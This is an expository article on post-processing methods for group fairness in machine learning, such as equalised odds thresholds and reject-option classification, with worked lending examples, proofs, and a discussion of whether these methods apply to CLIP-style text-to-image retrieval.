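# Post-processing fairness methods and whether they transfer to image and multimodal retrieval

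## Post-processing, group fairness and image retrieval: the basics

Post-processing methods make a trained machine-learning model treat demographic groups more equally without changing the model. A second, much simpler rule adjusts the model's outputs before anyone acts on them. The two best-known rules are for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang published one in 2012, called reject-option classification, which relabels uncertain cases near the decision boundary in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the other, which gives each group its own acceptance rule so that error rates are the same in every group.

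Finding images from a typed description is a different task, but systems that do it also show group disparities. Their operators often cannot retrain the underlying models, so researchers have tried post-processing on these systems as well.

### Scores, thresholds and fairness criteria

A lending model gives each applicant a score, R, and a higher score means that repayment is more likely. The bank picks a threshold t and lends to everyone who scores above it. Ŷ is the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal), Y is the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and A is the applicant's group, defined by a protected attribute such as gender or race. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

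An invented bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group 0, 60 would repay, and in group 1, 40 would, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. The first two columns of figures show the results when the bank uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. The other two show group 1's results when the bank lowers the threshold for that group only.

| | Group 0, threshold 0.5 | Group 1, threshold 0.5 | Group 1, threshold 0.4 | Group 1, threshold 0.3 |
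|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers accepted | 48 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Defaulters accepted | 10 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10% | 20% | 37% |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 58% | 30% | 44% | 58% |

The true positive rate, Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1}, is the bank's acceptance rate among people who would repay. The false positive rate, Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0}, is its acceptance rate among people who would not repay. With the common threshold, a person who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in group 0 and a 60% chance in group 1.

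Demographic parity holds when the bank accepts the same share of each group, whatever the true outcomes:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1}

A threshold of 0.3 for group 1 achieves this, with 58% of each group accepted, but the bank then lends to 37% of the defaulters in group 1 and only 25% of those in group 0. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank can meet the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They also object that the criterion rules out a perfect predictor, which in this example would accept 60 people from group 0 and 40 from group 1.

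Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay, and requires the same true positive rate in each group:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1}

Here a threshold of 0.4 for group 1 is enough. Equalised odds is stricter, because the false positive rates must match as well:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y}, for y = 0 and y = 1

None of the thresholds in the table equalizes both the true positive rates and the false positive rates across the groups. At 0.4, the true positive rates match, but the false positive rates are 25% and 20%. Group-specific thresholds often leave a gap like this, and Hardt and colleagues' method removes it by deciding some cases at random.

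Much of the appeal of both tests is that a perfect predictor passes them. But they rely on the recorded outcome Y being a sound standard. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan agree with critics that recorded outcomes often reflect existing injustice, and that equal error rates measured against such outcomes do no good. They also warn about the word "positive". In the loan example a positive prediction favours the applicant, but many lending models predict default, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. A positive is also unfavourable in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, so a false positive is someone the tool wrongly marks as a risk. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) recall in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* that an earlier investigation found higher false positive rates for people from marginalised groups.

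Real systems rarely meet any of these criteria exactly, so researchers report gaps. The demographic parity difference is the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least favoured groups, which is 0.28 at the common threshold above. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which is 0.20 here. Some studies instead report the ratio of acceptance rates (30/58, or about 0.52) and compare it with 0.8, a figure from a US guideline on employment discrimination. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, follows common practice in treating a demographic parity difference below 0.1 as acceptable, but describes this as a research convention with no legal force.

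### Before, during or after training

Withholding the protected attribute from a model mostly fails to prevent discrimination, because other features carry the same information. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of redlining, in which US businesses refused services to whole neighbourhoods by postal code, and so mostly to African Americans, without needing to record race. Several features that each reveal little about someone's group can also predict it well when combined.

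Methods that do more than this act at one of three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting examples so that group and outcome are less closely linked. In-processing changes the training itself. In adversarial debiasing, for example, a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first model is penalized whenever the second is right. Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs, for instance by moving a threshold or flipping a decision. The boundaries are not entirely sharp, since *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* also counts direct edits to a trained model's parameters as post-processing.

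Researchers have used post-processing less than pre-processing or in-processing. Of the 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one. But these figures describe research, where whoever writes the paper usually controls the training, and many organisations that rely on a model do not have that control. Narla points out that a vendor may retrain on its own schedule, or may sell only predictions through an API, which doesn't show customers how the model was built. Xian and colleagues describe the same obstacle with commercial language models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Customers receive the generated text and, at best, the probabilities behind it, so they can't use any fairness method that needs the model's internal weights.

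Access to the weights does not always help either. Anyone can download CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that matches images with text, but training it takes a great deal of data and computing power. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used 400 million pairs of images and texts, and their two largest models took 12 days on 256 graphics processors and 18 days on 592. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, called CLIP's training "almost unreproducible" for outsiders and gave that as their reason for working on its outputs instead.

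To choose thresholds that satisfy equalised odds, the bank needs a sample of past applicants whose score, group and true outcome it knows. After that it needs only each new applicant's score and group. Xian and colleagues call this setting attribute-aware. In the attribute-blind setting, the group is unknown at the moment of decision, so the method has to work from an estimate of it or do without. A standing objection to group-specific thresholds is that they openly treat people differently by group. In their favour, Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible one, no other classifier that meets equalised odds can perform better than the post-processed one.

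### How text-to-image search works

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, and similar items have embeddings that lie close together. CLIP produces embeddings with two networks, one for images and one for text. Radford and colleagues trained both networks on large batches of captioned images, adjusting them so that each image's embedding moved towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. A photograph of a welder and the words "a person welding" therefore end up with similar embeddings.

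Searching takes four steps. The system embeds the query. It embeds every image in the candidate pool, the collection from which it picks its results; in practice the operator does this once, in advance, and stores the embeddings. It then computes the cosine similarity between the query's embedding c and each image's embedding v,

S(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

which depends on the angle between the two lists and ignores their lengths. Finally it sorts the images by this number and returns the top K. With embeddings of only two numbers, a query at (3, 4) and an image at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while an image at (4, −3) gets 0 and drops down the list. The similarity is the image's score, much as R is the applicant's score, but the operator fixes the number of results and not a threshold.

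Real embeddings are far longer. Gemini Embedding 2, which Google released in March 2026, produces embeddings of 3,072 numbers. CLIP has separate networks for images and text, but this model processes text, images, video and audio in a single network, so it can also embed a mixture of them. The search procedure is the same. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Gemini Embedding 2* that the model ranked the correct photograph first for 62.9% of captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, compared with 53.1% for an older Google model.

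A large language model that accepts images can do the ranking instead, with the query and all the candidate images in one prompt. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (Dutta and Kanungo, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,000 queries with 25 candidate images each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about as accurate as Gemini Embedding 2, with no statistically significant difference. But GPT-4.1 took 6,100 seconds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 9,415, while the embedding model took 0.66 seconds using stored embeddings. This makes embeddings the practical choice for a pool of any size. All the systems tested were available only through paid APIs, so a customer who disliked the mix of people in the results could not have retrained any of them.

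Fairness research on image search concentrates on neutral queries, which are searches about people that name no group, such as "engineer" or "nurse". When Wang and colleagues gave CLIP the query "a person is cooking", only two of the top ten images showed women. Two common standards for the results are equal representation, where each group fills the same number of places, and proportional representation, where each group's share matches its share of a chosen reference population. If a quarter of the engineers in that population are women, five of the top 20 images should show women under proportional representation, compared with ten under equal representation. Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, aim for equal representation, arguing that a reference dataset may carry biases from how it was collected.

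Any change to the results may push out images that fit the query better, so researchers also measure Recall@K, the share of relevant images that are in the top K. If annotators have marked 20 images in the pool as relevant to "engineer" and 15 of them are in the top 50, Recall@50 is 75%. Kong and colleagues total this over all their queries and choose K large enough that a figure near 100% is possible. Wang and colleagues define Recall@K as the share of queries whose correct image is in the top K. The two definitions give the same number when every query has exactly one correct image, but otherwise the figures are not comparable. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, but Recall@K pools all groups together, so a page of 50 men can score very well on it.

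### Being refused and being misrepresented

Fairness researchers say a person suffers an allocational harm when they unfairly go without a resource or an opportunity because of the group they belong to, as when a bank wrongly refuses an applicant. The taxonomy *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach with bringing the idea into machine learning. It separates the loss of opportunities from the loss of money.

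Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that vision systems mostly cause representational harms, which hurt a group by changing what people believe about it. Image search is seldom used to allocate loans or jobs, but search engines have returned more men than women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". A single label can also stereotype, as when an image-tagging system applies the tag "nurse" to photographs of female doctors. A stereotype about who makes a good engineer may later influence who gets the job, but *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats representational harm as damaging in its own right.

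Reducing one representational harm may also add to another. Kong and colleagues' method for balancing search results needs a gender label for every image, which it gets from a binary gender classifier or from the search model itself. Katzman and colleagues object to binary gender classifiers because they reinforce the belief that gender is binary and visible in a photograph.

The difference between the harms matters a good deal for post-processing. Wrongly refusing a loan harms a particular person. Each refused applicant either would or would not have repaid, so an auditor can count the errors, and adjusting the thresholds can even them out across groups. Representational harm, as Katzman and colleagues describe it, affects the standing of a whole group, including members who have no pictures in the pool. Annotators can label which photographs show an engineer, but those labels don't determine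 how many of the engineers on the first page of results should be women. Hardt and colleagues, like Kamiran, Karim and Zhang before them, designed their methods for decisions about applicants, and it is not obvious that those methods, or the proofs behind them, can help group members who never appear in the search results.

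## What is proved about equalised odds post-processing

Hardt and colleagues call their adjusted decision rule a derived predictor. The rule can be random, but it depends only on the model's output (a yes-or-no prediction or a score) and the person's group. A bank that uses one cannot reconsider an applicant's income or employment history, so two applicants from the same group with the same score always have the same chance of a loan.

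A derived predictor can easily satisfy equalised odds, since a bank that approves everyone has true and false positive rates of 100% in both groups. The difficulty is keeping the harm from errors low. Hardt and colleagues assign each kind of error a loss, a number for how bad it is, and look for the derived predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy equalised odds.

### Starting from yes-or-no predictions

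If the model gives only a prediction Ŷ, there are four kinds of applicant: accepted or refused by the model, in group 0 or group 1. Four probabilities then describe any derived predictor Ỹ completely:

p_ya = Pr{Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = y, A = a}, for y = 0, 1 and a = 0, 1

In group 0, p₁₀ is the chance that someone the model accepts stays accepted, and p₀₀ is the chance that someone it refuses gets a loan after all. Setting them to 1 and 0 leaves the model's predictions alone. If FPRₐ and TPRₐ are the model's false and true positive rates in group a, the new rates are

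new FPRₐ = p₁ₐ · FPRₐ + p₀ₐ · (1 − FPRₐ)

new TPRₐ = p₁ₐ · TPRₐ + p₀ₐ · (1 − TPRₐ)

A group's false positive rate and true positive rate can be plotted as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. As the group's two probabilities vary from 0 to 1, this point covers a four-sided region. Its corners are (0, 0), where the bank refuses everyone; (1, 1), where it accepts everyone; the model's original point; and the point given by reversing every prediction. Derived predictors can reach every point in this region and none outside it. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where their regions overlap.

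The rates and the expected loss are all linear in the four probabilities. Finding the best point is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly and exactly:

minimise E[ℓ(Ỹ, Y)] over p₀₀, p₀₁, p₁₀ and p₁₁

subject to new FPR₀ = new FPR₁, new TPR₀ = new TPR₁, and 0 ≤ p_ya ≤ 1

Suppose that a second invented lender has false and true positive rates of (0.2, 0.8) in group 0 and (0.3, 0.7) in group 1. Group 1's region lies entirely inside group 0's, so the overlap is simply group 1's region, and with ordinary losses its best point is (0.3, 0.7). ("Ordinary" is quite a wide range here. If there are as many repayers as defaulters, one kind of error has to cost more than 7/3 times as much as the other before the lender would do better to accept everyone or refuse everyone.) Group 1 is already at this point. To bring group 0 there, the lender solves

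0.2 p₁₀ + 0.8 p₀₀ = 0.3

0.8 p₁₀ + 0.2 p₀₀ = 0.7

which gives p₁₀ = 5/6 and p₀₀ = 1/6. The lender flips one sixth of group 0's positive predictions and one sixth of its negative predictions, chosen at random. With 60 repayers and 60 defaulters in each group, the average results are:

| | Group 0 before | Group 0 after | Group 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers accepted | 48 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
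| Defaulters accepted | 12 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Correct decisions | 96 of 120 | 84 of 120 | 84 of 120 |

Ten people in group 0 lose their loans, eight of whom would have repaid, and ten others in group 0 gain loans, eight of whom will default. Decisions get worse for group 0 and don't change for group 1, yet this is the best equalised odds predictor the lender can derive from these predictions.

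Group 1 cannot do better because the model's predictions carry too little information about its members, and post-processing cannot add any. It can only discard information about group 0, which *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes as a loss inherent in the constraint. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this because the lender loses money until it learns to predict well for both groups, which gives it a reason to collect better data on group 1. Until then, though, the repayers in group 0 who lose their loans are also harmed.

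### Starting from scores

A score carries more information than a yes-or-no prediction, so working from scores can give a better result. The bank now has a choice of thresholds, and each threshold t gives one point in the plane for each group:

Cₐ(t) = (Pr{R > t | A = a, Y = 0}, Pr{R > t | A = a, Y = 1})

As the bank lowers the threshold, the point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and traces the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The more informative the score, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where the bank accepts every repayer and no defaulter. In the first bank's table, group 1's curve passes through (0.10, 0.60) at a threshold of 0.5, (0.20, 0.80) at 0.4 and (0.37, 0.90) at 0.3.

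With one fixed threshold per group, the bank can satisfy equalised odds only where the two groups' ROC curves meet. The curves always meet at both ends, but these points are useless to a lender because they mean approving everyone or no one. The curves may not meet anywhere else, and any other crossing may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error.

Choosing at random between two thresholds can give rates that no single threshold gives. Suppose the bank refuses everyone in group 1 who scores below 0.3, accepts everyone above 0.5 and flips a fair coin for those in between. It then accepts, on average, 30 of the 40 repayers (the 24 above 0.5 and half of the 12 in between) and 14 of the 60 defaulters (6 and half of 16). These acceptance rates, 75% for repayers and 23% for defaulters, are halfway between the points for the two thresholds. A weighted coin can give any other point on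 the straight line between them. All such mixtures fill the curve's convex hull, the region inside a string pulled tight around the curve. Two thresholds per group are always enough, because every point in the hull lies on a line between two points of the curve.

The coin flip above is worse than a single threshold of 0.4, which accepts 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters. The bank would use it only if group 0's score could accept no more than 75% of repayers at a false positive rate of 23%. An equalised odds predictor can only use points that lie in both hulls, because both groups must reach the same point. The best of these points lie on the upper left edge of the shared area, which follows whichever group's hull is lower, so the bank's predictions for every group are only as good as those for the group its score predicts worst.

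Different mixtures can produce the same rates. In their study of credit scores, Hardt and colleagues chose the one that randomised decisions for the fewest people. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, likewise minimise the expected number of decisions that post-processing changes. Some decisions still depend on chance, however. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, note that two people with identical features may get different decisions, which could itself seem unfair. A bank can avoid this by tolerating a small gap in error rates between groups.

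Equal opportunity does not require randomisation, because the groups' points only have to lie on the same horizontal line, which represents a shared true positive rate. A continuous ROC curve rises from 0% to 100%, so it crosses every such line, and the bank can use one fixed threshold per group. The first bank did this with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4, which gave both groups a true positive rate of 80%. To find the best pair of thresholds, the bank can search over the shared true positive rate. Hardt and colleagues show that the cost is a convex function of this rate, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

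This depends on the curve being continuous. The second lender has only yes-or-no predictions, so each group has a single useful point and no threshold to move. To lower group 0's true positive rate from 80% to 70%, the lender would have to randomly refuse one in eight of the people it had accepted from that group.

### The optimality theorems

A derived predictor ignores everything about a person except the score and the group. It might seem that a model trained from the start to satisfy equalised odds, with every feature available, could reach a lower expected loss. Hardt and colleagues prove that it cannot if the score is the best possible one,

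R* = E[Y | X, A]

which is the true probability that a person with features X in group A has a positive outcome. Statisticians call this score Bayes optimal.

The proof shows that for any fair rule, some derived predictor does equally well. Suppose one bank has a fair rule that uses every feature, and a second bank wants to match its performance using only score and group. When an applicant arrives with score r in group a, the second bank draws a random set of features from people in group a who also have score r, and applies the first bank's rule to those. This is a derived predictor because it uses only r and a from the applicant. Individual applicants may get different decisions from the two banks. But everyone with this score and group has the same probability r of repaying, so their other features don't help predict who will repay. Each combination of decision, group and outcome is therefore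 equally common at both banks, which gives them the same error rates and expected loss.

This argument works for any criterion that depends only on how often decisions, groups and outcomes occur together, including equalised odds, demographic parity and equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious.

Nobody has the perfect score in practice, so a second theorem covers scores that come close. It measures closeness with the conditional Kolmogorov distance:

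d_K(R, R*) = max over a and y, and over all thresholds t, of |Pr{R > t | A = a, Y = y} − Pr{R* > t | A = a, Y = y}|

For each of the four combinations of group and outcome, this compares the share of people above the threshold under the two scores, and it keeps the largest difference. If Ỹ is the best equalised odds predictor derived from the actual score R, and Y* is the best one possible, then

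E[ℓ(Ỹ, Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(Y*, Y)] + 2√2 · d_K(R, R*)

The factor 2√2 is the product of a bound on distance in the ROC plane and a bound on how loss changes with distance. Replacing R* with R shifts each point of a ROC curve by at most d_K horizontally and d_K vertically. The ideal common point may then be unattainable for one or both groups, but Hardt and colleagues show that both can attain some point within 2d_K of it. If no error has a loss greater than 1, moving a given distance in the plane changes the expected loss by at most √2 times that distance. When d_K is 0.01, the lender's expected loss is therefore at most 0.028 above the minimum, which is at most 28 extra errors per 1,000 applicants if every error has a loss of 1.

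The bound is less useful as a check on a real system, because computing d_K would require the perfect score. It also takes the worst of the four combinations, so a score that is excellent for most applicants but poor for the defaulters in one small group gets a weak guarantee. Both theorems compare fair predictors only with one another, and Hardt and colleagues warn that the best fair predictor may still be bad, or much worse than the original model. They recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

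### What the guarantee needs

Post-processing can satisfy equalised odds even with a nearly useless score, but the resulting predictor would be too inaccurate to use. The claim that no fair rule could do much better than the post-processed predictor requires a good score.

Equalising error rates requires outcome labels, which the bank normally has only for people it lent to. With yes-or-no predictions and two groups, an outside party could set the four probabilities without seeing individual records, using only eight counts, one for each combination of prediction, group and outcome.

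Hardt and colleagues treat these frequencies as known exactly. Xian and Zhao analyse the case where the bank estimates its rule from N people. The possible gap in error rates is inversely proportional to both the square root of N and the size of the smallest group, so if that group is half as large, the bank needs about four times as much data to keep the gap the same. For equalised odds, each combination of attribute and outcome is a separate group. A bank with few female defaulters in its sample may therefore fail to achieve equalised odds even if the sample includes many women.

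Besides knowing each new applicant's group, the bank needs a population that stays stable. If more people start to default, the error rates still stay equal as long as the scores of repayers and defaulters in each group keep the same distributions. They can become unequal if one group's scores change and the other's do not. Even if the error rates stay equal, the bank may want to lend to fewer people. It cannot simply raise every threshold a little because, as Xian and Zhao point out, changing the acceptance rate while staying fair means redoing the post-processing.

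None of these conditions concerns the type of data. Hardt and colleagues state that X may be "an abstract object, such as an image", and their proofs do not depend on its contents. The theorems therefore apply to a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about photographs, as long as every photograph has a true answer and a group.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, tested equalised odds post-processing on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 face photographs with yes-or-no annotations. Their models predicted whether annotators had marked a face as "attractive", as having a big nose or as having bags under the eyes, with gender or youth as the protected attribute. Across the six combinations, the method reduced the equalised odds difference from 14–45 percentage points to less than 4. It therefore works on images, but accuracy fell by 4 to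 11 points. For "attractive" and gender, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, while a different post-processing method, devised by Chen and colleagues, kept it at 79.3% with almost the same gap between the groups. With a perfect score, the two methods could not differ in this way, so the cause must be the scores or how the researchers applied the method. The theorems also place few requirements on the "true outcome". In this example it is an annotator's opinion of someone's looks, and equalised odds requires the model to agree with that opinion equally often for men and women.

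### Several attributes, many classes and unknown groups

Later work has relaxed most of the original restrictions. Jiang and Dobriban keep the ROC hulls but add further criteria, such as predictive parity, which requires the same share of accepted people to be real positives in every group. Satisfying all the criteria exactly is usually impossible, so the user sets a tolerance for each. A linear program looks for the best true and false positive rates within each group's hull, and the method mixes thresholds to reach them. Predictive parity involves a ratio of rates, which a linear program cannot handle directly, so Jiang and Dobriban solve the program once for each target value in a grid.

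A system can be fair on each protected attribute separately but unfair on their combinations. If a bank accepts 80% of young men and older women but only 40% of young women and older men, and the four groups are the same size, then it accepts 60% of men, women, young people and older people alike. Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, concentrate on the stricter standard, which treats every combination as its own group. They prove that when the groups are known, the best rule for criteria such as demographic parity and equal opportunity is still one threshold per group, and they extend the analysis to equalised odds. But two genders, five ethnic categories and four age bands already make 40 groups, and for equalised odds the bank needs enough repayers and enough defaulters in each.

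Many models choose among more than two answers, such as the occupation described in a biography. Xian and Zhao give the best fair rule for this case as well:

h(x) = the class y with the smallest value of r(x, y) + Σₖ g(x, k) · w(y, k)

Here r(x, y) is the expected loss from choosing class y, for instance the probability that it is wrong. The second term corrects for fairness, with g(x, k) the probability that the person belongs to group k and w(y, k) a weight. If the model assigns "surgeon" to women too rarely, a negative weight lowers the sum for that class when the person is probably a woman, which makes the rule more likely to choose it. A linear program finds the weights. With 28 occupations and two genders, equalised odds takes 3,136 constraints. The rule is optimal if r and g are exact and ties between classes almost never occur. Xian and Zhao add tiny random noise to the losses to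 break any ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, prove a similar result that allows for ties and randomises between the tied classes.

Because g is a probability, these rules also work when a person's group is unknown. The simplest case is demographic parity with yes-or-no decisions, where each person's threshold is an average of the group thresholds, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group. If the thresholds are 0.5 for group 0 and 0.4 for group 1, someone with a 75% chance of belonging to group 1 has a threshold of 0.425. Equalised odds is harder because the rule needs the probability of each combination of group and true outcome.

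Xian and Zhao prove that when these probabilities are wrong, the gap between groups can exceed the chosen tolerance by as much as the error in g, as they measure it. The possible loss of accuracy also grows as the tolerance shrinks, so strict fairness with a poor group predictor can greatly reduce accuracy. The gap stays within the tolerance if g is multicalibrated, meaning that it is right on average among people who receive the same class costs and the same group probabilities, even if it is wrong about some individuals.

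Chen and colleagues reach a similar rule for yes-or-no decisions by asking which of the model's decisions to reverse. They give each decision a bias score,

s(x) = f(x) / η(x)

where f(x) measures how far reversing the decision would narrow the gap between groups, and η(x) is the model's confidence, from 0 for a toss-up to 1 for certainty. For demographic parity, the method reverses decisions whose bias score passes a threshold. These tend to be uncertain acceptances of people who probably belong to the advantaged group, and uncertain refusals of people who probably do not. Equalised odds takes two bias scores, one for each true outcome, and the method reverses a decision when a weighted sum of them exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the most accurate fair rule if the probabilities are right and the scores vary continuously. The second condition can fail for equalised odds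 when the group is known, and the best rule may then need a coin flip again.

The group probabilities can come from a model that was not trained to predict them. In one experiment on CelebA, Chen and colleagues used CLIP to compare each face with four phrases, such as "a photo of Attractive Male", and converted the similarities into probabilities for the four combinations of attractiveness and gender. They still needed a labelled validation set to choose the weights. With a target of 5 percentage points, the equalised odds difference on new photographs fell from 24.1 points to 1.0, and accuracy fell from 81.6% to 79.9%. With a stricter target of 1 point, the difference was 1.0 on the validation photographs but 5.4 on the new ones.

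## Reject-option classification as a decision rule

In 2012, Kamiran, Karim and Zhang had arrived at much the same rule as Chen and colleagues, but they started from the assumption that a biased decision-maker mainly changes the result for borderline applicants.

### A fixed bias near the boundary

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, set out a model of how this happens. A decision-maker first gives each applicant a merit score r without considering their group. Bias then shifts every score by a fixed amount b:

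r* = r + b for the advantaged group

r* = r − b for the disadvantaged group

Suppose the bank lends to everyone with r* above 0.5, b is 0.1 and women are the disadvantaged group. A man with a merit score of 0.45 ends up at 0.55 and gets a loan, while a woman with a merit score of 0.55 ends up at 0.45 and doesn't. But a woman at 0.9 still gets a loan, and a man at 0.2 still doesn't. The bias changes the outcome only for people whose merit score is within 0.1 of the threshold. Žliobaitė and colleagues cite experiments in social science that fit this pattern.

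A model trained on the bank's past decisions learns r* and not r, even if it never sees gender. If b is known, setting the threshold on r* at 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men restores the unbiased decisions exactly, because both thresholds correspond to a merit score of 0.5.

Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, treat a trained model's score as roughly equivalent to r*. They suggest estimating the bias from a dataset free of discrimination, or asking an expert to inspect borderline cases. A bank with a history of biased lending is unlikely to have such a dataset, so in practice the width of the affected zone depends on judgement or tuning.

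### The rule and its two thresholds

Let p be the model's probability that an applicant will repay, and choose a number θ between 0.5 and 1. Normally the bank accepts anyone with p above 0.5. Reject-option classification makes an exception for uncertain cases:

if max(p, 1 − p) ≤ θ, accept members of the disadvantaged group and refuse members of the advantaged group

With θ = 0.6, the exception covers everyone with p from 0.4 to 0.6, which Kamiran and colleagues call the critical region. Here are six invented applicants, with group 1 disadvantaged:

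| Applicant | Group | p | Normal decision | Decision with θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.35 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 1 | 0.48 | Refuse | Accept |
| C | 1 | 0.56 | Accept | Accept |
| D | 0 | 0.42 | Refuse | Refuse |
| E | 0 | 0.58 | Accept | Refuse |
| F | 0 | 0.65 | Accept | Accept |

Four applicants are in the critical region, but only B and E get a different decision. The bank used to accept one of three applicants from group 1 and two of three from group 0. Now it accepts two from group 1 and one from group 0, which overcorrects the disparity. With θ = 0.55, only B's decision would change, and the bank would accept two from each group. Kamiran and colleagues recommend choosing θ on a validation dataset for this reason.

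The rule can also be read as a statement about costs. Suppose that refusing a repayer from the disadvantaged group costs θ/(1 − θ), and so does accepting a defaulter from the advantaged group, while the other two errors cost 1. At θ = 0.6 the penalised errors cost 1.5 times as much as the others. The bank should accept a member of the disadvantaged group when the expected cost of accepting is no higher than that of refusing:

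1 − p ≤ p · θ/(1 − θ), which simplifies to p ≥ 1 − θ

For the advantaged group, the condition is

(1 − p) · θ/(1 − θ) < p, which simplifies to p > θ

Reject-option classification is therefore a pair of group-specific thresholds, 0.4 and 0.6 in this example. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes the method as two thresholds that achieve demographic parity while staying as close as possible to 0.5. The original rule is more restrictive because a single θ moves both thresholds by the same amount, so it could not reproduce the first bank's remedy, which lowered group 1's threshold to 0.3 and left group 0's at 0.5.

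*Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) points out that reject-option classification changes uncertain decisions, whereas equalised odds post-processing flips decisions at random. The paper defines θ as the distance from the decision boundary of 0.5, so its θ = 0.1 is equivalent to θ = 0.6 in Kamiran and colleagues' notation. The R package *fairmodels* (2021) also defines θ as a distance, so a user who entered 0.6 would have every decision made by group alone.

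### Ensembles and comparisons with similar people

When a model gives no usable probabilities, Kamiran and colleagues train several models and use the share of votes instead. If three of five models would accept an applicant, the larger share is 0.6, and at θ = 0.6 the applicant's group determines the decision. A four-to-one vote would stand. Setting θ just below 1 puts every split vote in the critical region, so an applicant from the disadvantaged group needs only one vote in favour, while one from the advantaged group needs all five. Kamiran and colleagues compare this to an admissions committee with a few prejudiced members, who can block a borderline candidate but not an outstanding one. The method changes more decisions when the models disagree more, so fairness depends on the choice of models as well as on θ.

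Both versions relabel everyone in the critical region, whether or not the group difference has an acceptable explanation. Žliobaitė and colleagues imagine a university that accepts 20% of applicants to medicine and 40% to computer science, whatever their gender. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine and 200 to computer science; for 1,000 men, the numbers are reversed. The university therefore accepts 24% of women and 36% of men. To close this gap without changing how selective the programmes are, it would have to favour women over men applying to the same programme. Kamiran and colleagues argue that their rule removes unexplained differences first, but the rule does not check which programme anyone applied to.

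Their third version does make such a check by imitating situation testing, a procedure used in discrimination cases in which two similar applicants from different groups apply for the same thing. For each woman in the critical region, the method finds the most similar men in the data and gives her the label that most of them have. It does the same for men in the region, using similar women. This changes fewer decisions, so reaching the same overall gap may take a wider region. Because the method uses applicants' features again, it is no longer a derived predictor in Hardt and colleagues' sense, and no pair of thresholds can reproduce it.

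### How AIF360 chooses the boundary and margin

AIF360, an open-source library of fairness methods, varies the boundary instead of fixing it at 0.5. Its code tries 100 boundaries between 0.01 and 0.99 and, for each one, 50 margins from zero to the widest that keeps both thresholds between 0 and 1. A boundary c with margin m gives thresholds of c − m for the disadvantaged group and c + m for the other. Within the resolution of the grid, this covers every pair in which the disadvantaged group's threshold is no higher than the other group's. For example, the first bank's thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 correspond to a boundary of 0.4 with a margin of 0.1.

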